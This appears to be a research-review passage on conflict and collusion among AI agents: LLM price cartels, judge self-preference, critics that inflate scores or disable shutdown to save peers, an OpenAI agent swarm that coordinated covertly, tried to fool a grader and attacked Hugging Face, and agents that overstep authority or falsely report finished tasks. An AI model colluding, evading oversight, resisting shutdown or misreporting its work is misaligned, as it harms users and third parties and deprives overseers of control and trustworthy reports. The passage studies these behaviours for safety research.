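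Less obvious incompatibilities are easier to create. If a planner tells five searchers to be thorough but gives them one token budget to share, they face much the same problem as the researchers' agents in the API key environment. The bus-lane writer and its over-strict critic are another example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, warns that unresolved role conflicts lead to contradictory outputs or infinite loops. It offers this as practical advice and does not measure how often these failures occur.

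A case in the private-files study shows how such a conflict could harm a user. A security agent identified a malicious software package and called for a block, but a release engineer agent, which had the authority to act, shipped the code anyway. A critic in a composite agent is in the same position as the security agent if another component can ignore its verdict.

Some designers have agents argue for different answers. In these systems, agreeing too soon can be as harmful as fighting. According to *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), debaters and judges that were too agreeable ended disagreements before reaching the correct answer, and accuracy fell below that of single agents. The agents failed to maintain the disagreement the designer wanted, which is a different problem from having incompatible goals.

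Several other experiments come close to measuring goal conflict under one user. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks involving contradictory reports from other agents, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7%. But the agent could resolve each contradiction by looking up a fact, so the tasks mainly test whether agents can find the truth and act on it. In the exchange game by Yadav and colleagues, agents withheld information, which is closer to a difference in objectives, but those agents earned separate payoffs and had compatible role prompts.

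Researchers at Anthropic gave agents different roles but a common goal in simulated consultancies and software teams. The teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. Dividing work into roles can evidently change which considerations determine the solution, but this comparison doesn't establish that the team members' goals conflicted.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of incompatible role prompts on one user's task. To do that, researchers could keep the model, facts, tools and budget the same and change only the roles. In the bus-lane example, they could give the writer and critic the same documents, vary the critic's penalty for rejecting a draft, and count how often the user gets the correct cost. They would also need to run the team with compatible roles for comparison.

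## Experiments on collusion between agents

Agents can also fail a user by cooperating with each other. For example, if a critic agent is too lenient with a writer agent, the user has no real check on the writing. Most experiments on collusion have studied sellers rather than critics, because economists can calculate the price that competition should produce and compare it with the price the agents charge.

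A pricing agent that colludes at buyers' expense is usually still pursuing its assigned goal, its own firm's profit, whereas a critic that colludes with a writer works against the user they both serve. Pricing experiments can therefore show when agents manage to cooperate, but not whether a critic would have any reason to collude.

### When collusion pays

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with two sellers. In a numerical version, each unit costs a seller 2, and a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 14 − 2*p* + *q* units per round. Sellers that care only about the current round both charge 6. A single owner of both firms would charge 8. The table gives one seller's profit per round.

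| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 8** | 36 | 24 |
| **Seller charges 6** | 40 | 32 |

In a single round, each seller earns more by charging 6 whatever the rival does, although both would earn more if they both charged 8 than if they both charged 6. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated contact can make the high price stable. Suppose each seller charges 8 until either of them charges 6, and then charges 6 forever. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price at 8 is worth 36/(1 − *δ*). Cutting it is worth 40 now and 32 in every later round, or 40 + 32*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the high price is at least as good if

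*δ* ≥ (40 − 36)/(40 − 32) = 0.5

A seller that can choose any price would cut to 6.5 and earn 40.5, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53. Both sellers have to meet the condition, because one impatient seller is enough to end the arrangement. For a seller with *δ* = 0.4, keeping the price is worth 60 and cutting it is worth 61.3.

The sellers also need to see each other's moves. If a price cut stays hidden for one round, the seller that cuts earns 40 twice before its rival responds, and the threshold rises to 0.71.

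Agents that share a reward can collude without a second round. If each agent's reward is the two firms' combined profit, a price cut lowers that reward from 72 to 64, so neither agent gains by cutting. Full shared credit solves Holmström's problem of private effort, but it can make one agent an unreliable check on another. For example, a critic that is rewarded whenever the writer's draft passes has a reason to pass every draft.

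Copies of one model may also be able to collude without repeated play. If two copies always make the same choice, the only possible profits are 36 each and 32 each, so an agent that takes this into account will charge 8. But copies can also make the same bad choice. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

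### Pricing experiments

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for their goods, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

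The matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs also arrive at the same price when they compete hard. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how high the prices were, which Anthropic does not report for these runs.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with no contact except through their prices. Each agent could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers asked the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Prices settled above the competitive level with both main prompts, and with one of them profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with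 GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the agents charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. Both changes also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

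Small differences in wording also affected prices. The prompt that produced lower prices included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When only one of the two agents had this reminder, it charged less than its rival and earned more, which is consistent with the payoff table.

Another result looks like a problem for the theory. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, and prices hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 under a similar prompt). But an agent with a mild preference for earlier profits could still have a discount factor well above 0.5. Keppo and colleagues varied patience more strongly by changing the period over which agents should maximize profit. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1, with these results:

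| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the two-seller model predicts. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Using models of different sizes for the writer and the critic may therefore do little to keep them independent.

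The results for four and five sellers are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, in which groups of up to eight colluded. Anthropic used different models and gave some groups a private channel, and either could explain the difference.

The form in which agents receive information may also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the raw history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played against each other. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries.

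Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", partly because of its legal meaning. Another of their results supports this caution. Two copies of UCB, a simple statistical learning rule that doesn't use language or reason about its rival, also kept prices close to the maximum, so high prices can arise without any plan to cooperate. Language models sometimes write such plans down, which gives investigators evidence beyond the price.

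Agents can also avoid competition by dividing markets between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents did this when selling several products under *Cournot* competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The AI testing company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines and try to finish with the most money. In a run that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked," according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

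Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the cartels, along with lying and threats to rivals, to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic used this training for Opus 4.7 but not for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared after this change is only partly true.

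The explanation from training is plausible, since an agent that learns to protect itself against hostile rivals could also become more ruthless towards ordinary ones. But the two models may differ in other ways, so a stricter test would compare models that differ only in whether they had the business training.

The next models were no less likely to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also communicated far more with the other agents, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal.

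These agreements can be fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the two-seller game, this move earns the seller 40 and its rival 24.

### Judges that favour their own answers

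Critics in composite agents are often copies of the model whose work they check. In many experiments, a model acting as a judge preferred its own answers to those of other models. This tendency, called self-preference, could make a critic too lenient even if it has not agreed to collude with the model it checks.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge's bias toward its own answers by comparing its scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' true quality. If a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the gold score is 7, the extra point counts as bias. The simplest measure, how often a judge picks its own answer, is misleading because a strong model's answers may really be better.

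*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) takes a similar approach to medical answers, using a panel of other models' judgments instead of a gold score. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for answer order and for how generous each judge was in general. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken it.

The researchers expected judges to favour themselves more when they could see which model had written each answer, but showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. This is evidence against the idea that judges are simply loyal to their own names. A judge may still recognize its own style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. Even this does not prove loyalty, because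 a model's most recognizable answers may also contain its most typical mistakes.

Hard questions also make self-preference difficult to measure, because a judge that can't solve a question may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

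That correction separates self-preference from the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't show why a judge favours its own answers. A model that misread a question when answering it may misread it the same way when judging, and it would then favour its wrong answer because it judged that answer to be correct.

### Blind spots and motivated leniency

A critic may miss a fault because it shares the writer's blind spot and makes the same mistake, or it may detect the fault and pass the work anyway out of motivated leniency. The user gets the same bad report in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better evidence or a different model can fix a blind spot, while the remedy for motivated leniency is to change what the critic gains or loses by its verdict.

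Suppose a critic accepts the bus-lane report with the incomplete cost of 7 million. In the first step of the two-step test, investigators give the critic the bill for the second phase, point out that the report must include it, and ask for a new verdict. If the critic now rejects the report, it had probably missed the problem the first time. If it still accepts, investigators can keep the report and evidence the same and change only who wrote the report, what happens to the writer after a rejection, or how the scaffold rewards the critic. If the critic accepted the report because of a blind spot about bus-lane costs, none of these changes should affect its verdict.

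This second comparison can miss a motive that is present in every version. For example, a critic that always tries to please other agents may be equally lenient to all writers. The critic's private reasoning can help reveal such a motive, especially if the critic notes the error there before approving the report.

Most self-preference studies vary who wrote the text being judged or compare the judge's verdicts with an outside standard. They don't give the judge the correct answer and ask it to judge again, so they detect bias well but explain it poorly.

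### Critics that protect other models

In 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested for motivated leniency more directly. They had a critic evaluate another model whose work was bad enough to fail, and a failing score meant that the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the critic to protect the other model, but it could learn about the threat of shutdown and its own history with that model from documents or stored memories.

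In Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, all seven models protected their peers at significant rates. Some critics inflated scores to keep a peer above the threshold for shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, and it noted in its reasoning that this would save the peer. Such reasoning is much stronger evidence of motivated leniency than a wrong score alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task. The highest rates in the study, up to 99.7%, are for disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for lenient grading.

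An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The researchers varied how well the critic and the peer had worked together, using trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. In most scenarios, critics protected trusted peers more. The peer's work was equally bad each time, so a blind spot can't explain why leniency increased with trust. The size of the effect is less certain. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model.

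The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Across four models, critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty between AI systems. Kahn reports that the original team considered several other explanations, including role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. The result with the human is consistent with both but doesn't distinguish between them.

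A critic in an ordinary scaffold would rarely expect a rejection to shut down the writer and would more often expect it to lead to another round of revision. These experiments therefore probably overstate how lenient critics in a typical team would be in order to protect the writer. Ordinary critics are often lenient for more mundane reasons, such as the careless checking by TeamBench's verifiers.

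### Giving in to the group

A critic that discusses its verdict with the other agents may also give in to them, as overly agreeable agents did in the debates described earlier. Anderson notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

An agent that changes its mind because three others disagree may be sincerely trying to find the right answer, though such conformity can look like collusion. Researchers can check for conformity by recording each agent's verdict before and after the discussion. If a critic privately rejects a draft, then accepts it after hearing only that the others approve, the critic has changed its verdict because of the group's opinion. A change made after seeing a new document may instead reflect good reasoning.

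Some agents also trust other agents too readily. Anthropic tested this by giving a listener reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener had to make a decision, such as choosing the best route, and could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making a critic more suspicious in general does not fully solve the problem, because it might then dismiss the one agent that has the decisive fact.

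### Organizations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments with simulated consultancies and software teams mentioned earlier. The researchers gave each team a business goal that conflicted with ethical behaviour, and on 12 tasks they compared the teams with single agents using the same model. Ten tasks were consulting projects based on US enforcement actions. In one of these, the client was a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients should be treated for sepsis.

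With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the consulting tasks' seven-point ethics scale, which measured adherence to Anthropic's published principles for the model. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and refusals got a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that addressed the client's request, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

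The transcripts suggest two main causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow subtasks and left out the ethical constraints. An agent that only had to produce a financial projection had little reason to consider who might be harmed, whereas a single agent working alone saw the whole problem. This resembles a coordination failure, because the agents doing the work were never told about a consideration that would have mattered.

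Second, the agents that did notice a problem often failed to change the outcome. In the consultancies, other agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. The study doesn't establish that these agents agreed to suppress dissent. They may simply have been trying to finish their own subtasks, although from outside their behavior looks much like collusion against the objectors.

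Reviewers in the software teams were deferential and often just ran the existing tests before accepting the work. In one run, a coding agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation because false articles attracted more views. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself, yet approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. It seems unlikely that the reviewer missed the problem completely, since it had already found a better approach, but the example does not show what it gained by approving. According to Shen and colleagues, simple interventions that relied on more review did not close the gap.

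The ethics gap between teams and single agents depended less on the organization's structure than on the model. Across 90 randomly sampled consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, the gap did not depend strongly on who could contact whom. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task, falling from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In news recommendation it stayed at 0.142 because the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

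## Conflict and collusion outside planned experiments

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to cooperate or attack anything. The incident had no payoff table or comparison group, so its value as evidence depends on what observers saw and how much they could access.

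OpenAI investigated its own agents and published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. It also let three outside researchers work on site for six days over three visits. Two were from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

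### From separate runs to an organized group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help where others could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July the group had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

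No scaffold had given these agents roles, but they soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and began sending out assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% as other coordinators emerged. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 runs sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share of runs could be from about 15% to 49%.

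The group came to resemble a hybrid team and could change direction quickly. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some only briefly.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that the investigators had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but this does not establish that the group depended on its coordinators. Many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, and the attack had produced little that the group could use.

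### Agents that put their own task at risk

Some experiments could help the whole group but might leave the agent that ran them unable to finish its own task. Holmström's model predicts too few volunteers for such work, because one agent bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. Yet many agents volunteered, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. The o3 agents in the exchange game, by contrast, had withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves.

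The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left. One agent agreed to a test that might crash it for good, announced what it was about to do, and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It gave in after a recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the agent could no longer pass its own task anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others.

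Judging by the recruiter's argument, the volunteers often gave up less than it appears. Many believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, an agent that thought it could still pass cancelled its version of a risky experiment minutes before submitting, although it had been the first to propose that kind of experiment. It judged the danger to its result too great for what the others would learn.

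### Good coordination, poor service of the goal

Each agent had instructions to use the specified weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail. Within hours, the group could produce the secret strings without breaking into the software. But many agents had read the test's published description and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the strings. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the grader worked.

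OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The strings the agents already had would have passed, and OpenAI concluded that the whole effort did not improve the score.

Each of these agents had its own task and no user had asked for a team, so they weren't parts of one composite agent. Their cooperation was still collusion in the sense used for composite agents, because OpenAI had meant them to work independently. They shared discoveries, divided labour and kept promises even when this was to their disadvantage, and Wijk and colleagues believe that they reached milestones no single agent of similar ability could have reached. None of this served the assigned goal of solving each task in the specified way, although a dashboard that tracked messages answered and assignments completed would have made them look like an excellent team.

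The two-step test helps separate the agents' errors from their objectives here. If OpenAI had told every agent that the grader checked only the string, the attack would have lost its main purpose, so a shared false belief explains much of the harm to Hugging Face. But the agents would presumably still have submitted the strings they had obtained improperly instead of doing the task they had been given.

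### Holds, vetoes and ignored requests

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could post a hold to make others wait, claim ownership of a piece of work, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

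The rules often failed too. One agent proposed a higher-stakes step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too short for anyone to respond. Another found that someone had changed its shared code despite a hold. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent, much as the agents in the migration experiment had taken each other for saboteurs. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking another team's queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

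The changed code looks like a coordination failure, since the agent responsible may not have known about the hold. The blocked queue is a better candidate for goal conflict, because the behaviour continued after the requests had apparently supplied the missing information. But the agent may never have read those requests, as often happened in the personal assistant experiments.

Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but was unsure whether this was ethical, so it asked the group to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

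The same practice could also override an agent's restraint. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognized that nobody had authorized this, and paused. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. How this group settled disagreements depended on who posted an order or an objection in time.

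A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI also says that some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, although in the example message it gives, the agent only declines to join in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

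### Why the agents followed each other

OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. Its technical report describes rare cases during training in which agents without the tool improvised a channel and the training process reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

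According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that subagent training was important in making agents defer to one another. In its written accounts, OpenAI attributes only the communication to this training, and says separately that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from others. Anderson's account is plausible because a model rewarded for carrying out an orchestrator's assignments could learn to treat any well-formed assignment as binding. The agent that accepted "GO" as authorization behaved this way.

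But most of the agents expected to benefit from the attack, so they didn't need to be deferential to join it. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could receive more than one label, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited a wish to help the others. Agents with the same problem will cooperate out of self-interest if a solution found by one of them works for all.

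The agents could also see this common interest. In a talk reported in SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), Eric Wallace of OpenAI said that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. This reasoning would explain much of the sharing without any learned obedience, but it explains less well why agents gave up their own runs.

The tasks and budgets also mattered. OpenAI identified 198 of the test's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part, probably because they had more time to run out of legitimate ideas. In training, the research model had sometimes earned reward for probing its surroundings and getting around restrictions.

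Anderson points out that the agents the group influenced may have been easy to persuade, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Their peers' behaviour may have given them a justification for something they were already inclined to do. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation for the swarm "relatively mundane". Copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks and able to leave each other notes, might well form such a group without a prior plan.

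These explanations are compatible, and the incident can't show how much each contributed. A direct test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in subagent training. Both would receive requests from a peer with no authority, including some that bring the receiving agent no benefit. If the version with subagent training dropped its own task more often, that would support the deference explanation. Anderson would find that result less worrying than the alternative, that agents had learned to cooperate as a general strategy for getting what they want.

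In one relevant comparison, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on instructions and surroundings, but the comparison changed the scaffold and system prompt together, and it measured break-ins rather than deference. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* warns against mistaking suppressed symptoms of misalignment for a reduction in misalignment itself. It also argues that the warning signs were not well hidden, since probing and communication both became more frequent during training.

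### What the investigators could see

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for the subagent explanation comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They therefore couldn't repeat a run with one fact, instruction or message changed, as the two-step test requires.

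Their view of the incident depended on which transcripts they received. For the first two visits, they relied on a selection of about 285, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The later set probably covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had altered, though all the alterations found were small tests.

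Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarize them, then checked selected passages by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's actions had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. The leniency that model judges show towards their own answers may therefore have affected the evidence.

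The transcripts can't be used to estimate a general rate of collusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it selected the later transcripts by searching for contact with the board. Agents that never found the board are missing, so the investigators couldn't compare them with those that did. The figure of 1,200 also overstates the independent evidence, because the agents read and copied one another. For estimating how often isolated agents form such a group, the July board is closer to one observation than to 1,200, and the earlier boards that OpenAI's agents had built since May are additional observations.

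### Collusion and conflict in one model

Anderson recounts a similar case involving a different company's model. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and had used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI incident. The case shows that unsanctioned cooperation isn't limited to one company's models, but it can't be used to test the subagent explanation, because Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way and hasn't confirmed this.

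Anthropic's system card also records Mythos 5 doing the opposite, in an unplanned fight over computing resources. The fight could have been a coordination failure. An agent that shuts down an unfamiliar program to free up capacity may be putting its own task first, or it may think the program is left over from an earlier job. Repeating the run after telling each agent who owned each program would help distinguish these explanations.

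Whether copies cooperate or fight may depend on what they have to share. Information about a grader stays just as useful to an agent after it passes it on, whereas computing capacity used by one agent isn't available to the next. The OpenAI group fits this pattern. Its members shared discoveries freely, and the quarrels described above were over a queue and a piece of shared code. This hypothesis rests on only a few cases, but researchers could test it by giving the same agents enough capacity for everyone in some runs and too little in others.

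Multi-agent systems can also cause harm without collusion or conflict. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. The subagents did their assigned work and the system served its operators, so it was coherent in the sense used here. The harm came from the goal the hackers had given it.

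### Agents that many people could instruct

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied agents in a setting closer to everyday use. For two weeks in February 2026, six agents ran continuously with their own email accounts, long-term memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but other people could also message it, and some agents could talk to each other. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

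The documented failures include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and defamatory claims that agents passed to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed otherwise. Such a false report can mislead a whole team even if every member has the same goal.

One case involved conflicting loyalties within a single agent. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The reset harmed its owner by cutting off Ash's access to its mail, and Ash didn't reliably check that the secret was gone.

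Ash had followed instructions from someone with no authority over the account, just as the OpenAI agent had followed a peer's "GO". This time the instructions came from a human, which suggests another explanation for why the OpenAI agent deferred. Agents may be too ready to accept insistent instructions from anyone, whether or not they have learned to work as subagents. Two episodes with different models aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

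Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. Their results are also weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone, because humans initiated most of the agents' actions and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, ran for days without asking a human anything.

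## How the brain selects one action among several

Animals also need arbitration. A rat's brain has separate systems for feeding, drinking and escaping, and several can be active at once, but they share one mouth and one set of legs. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) call this the selection problem and propose that vertebrates solve it with the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain that would act as a central switch.

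When actions compete, the most urgent one should usually win, so the brain needs a common measure of urgency, called salience. The salience of feeding, for example, depends on how hungry a rat is and whether food is nearby. Once an action has won, the losing systems should not interfere with it. The winner also needs some persistence. Otherwise, a rat that is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty would take a bite, become slightly thirstier than it is hungry, take a sip, and keep switching, which researchers call dithering.

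Selection also happens at several levels, and each choice narrows the options at the next level. A rat that has decided to feed still has to choose between approaching the food and picking it up, and then between patterns of muscle activity.

### Why a central switch needs fewer connections

The simplest way to settle conflicts is a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of behaviour in which higher layers could override lower ones. This works when there are few goals, but the designer has to rank every behaviour in advance, which becomes difficult as the robot gets more complex. Adult vertebrates also appear to be more flexible than a fixed ranking would allow.

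Another solution is mutual inhibition, in which each system suppresses all the others. A system with a small lead suppresses the others more strongly, which weakens their suppression of it, so the lead grows until there is a clear winner. But each of the *n* systems needs a connection to each of the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) connections in total. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection to the switch and one back, or 2*n* in total.

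For 20 systems, mutual inhibition uses 380 connections and a central switch uses 40. Adding a 21st system takes 40 more connections with mutual inhibition but only 2 more with the switch. For three systems, such as feeding, drinking and escape, both designs use six connections, so the switch saves connections only when there are more than three systems.

This count leaves out the wiring inside the switch, which still has to compare all its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia use mutual inhibition internally, where the connections are short. The saving would then be in long connections across the brain. A separate switch also lets evolution modify the feeding system without disturbing how the brain chooses between feeding and escape.

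These arguments show that a central switch would be efficient, but not that the brain has one. Redgrave and colleagues also accept that selection probably occurs throughout the brain. They propose that the basal ganglia specifically resolve conflicts between systems that are far apart.

### The circuit, step by step

In a model that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published in 2001, each possible action has its own channel through the basal ganglia. *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, by Humphries and Gurney, explains how the model works.

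Neurons in the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at about 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit the areas that produce movement. With no other input, they suppress every action.

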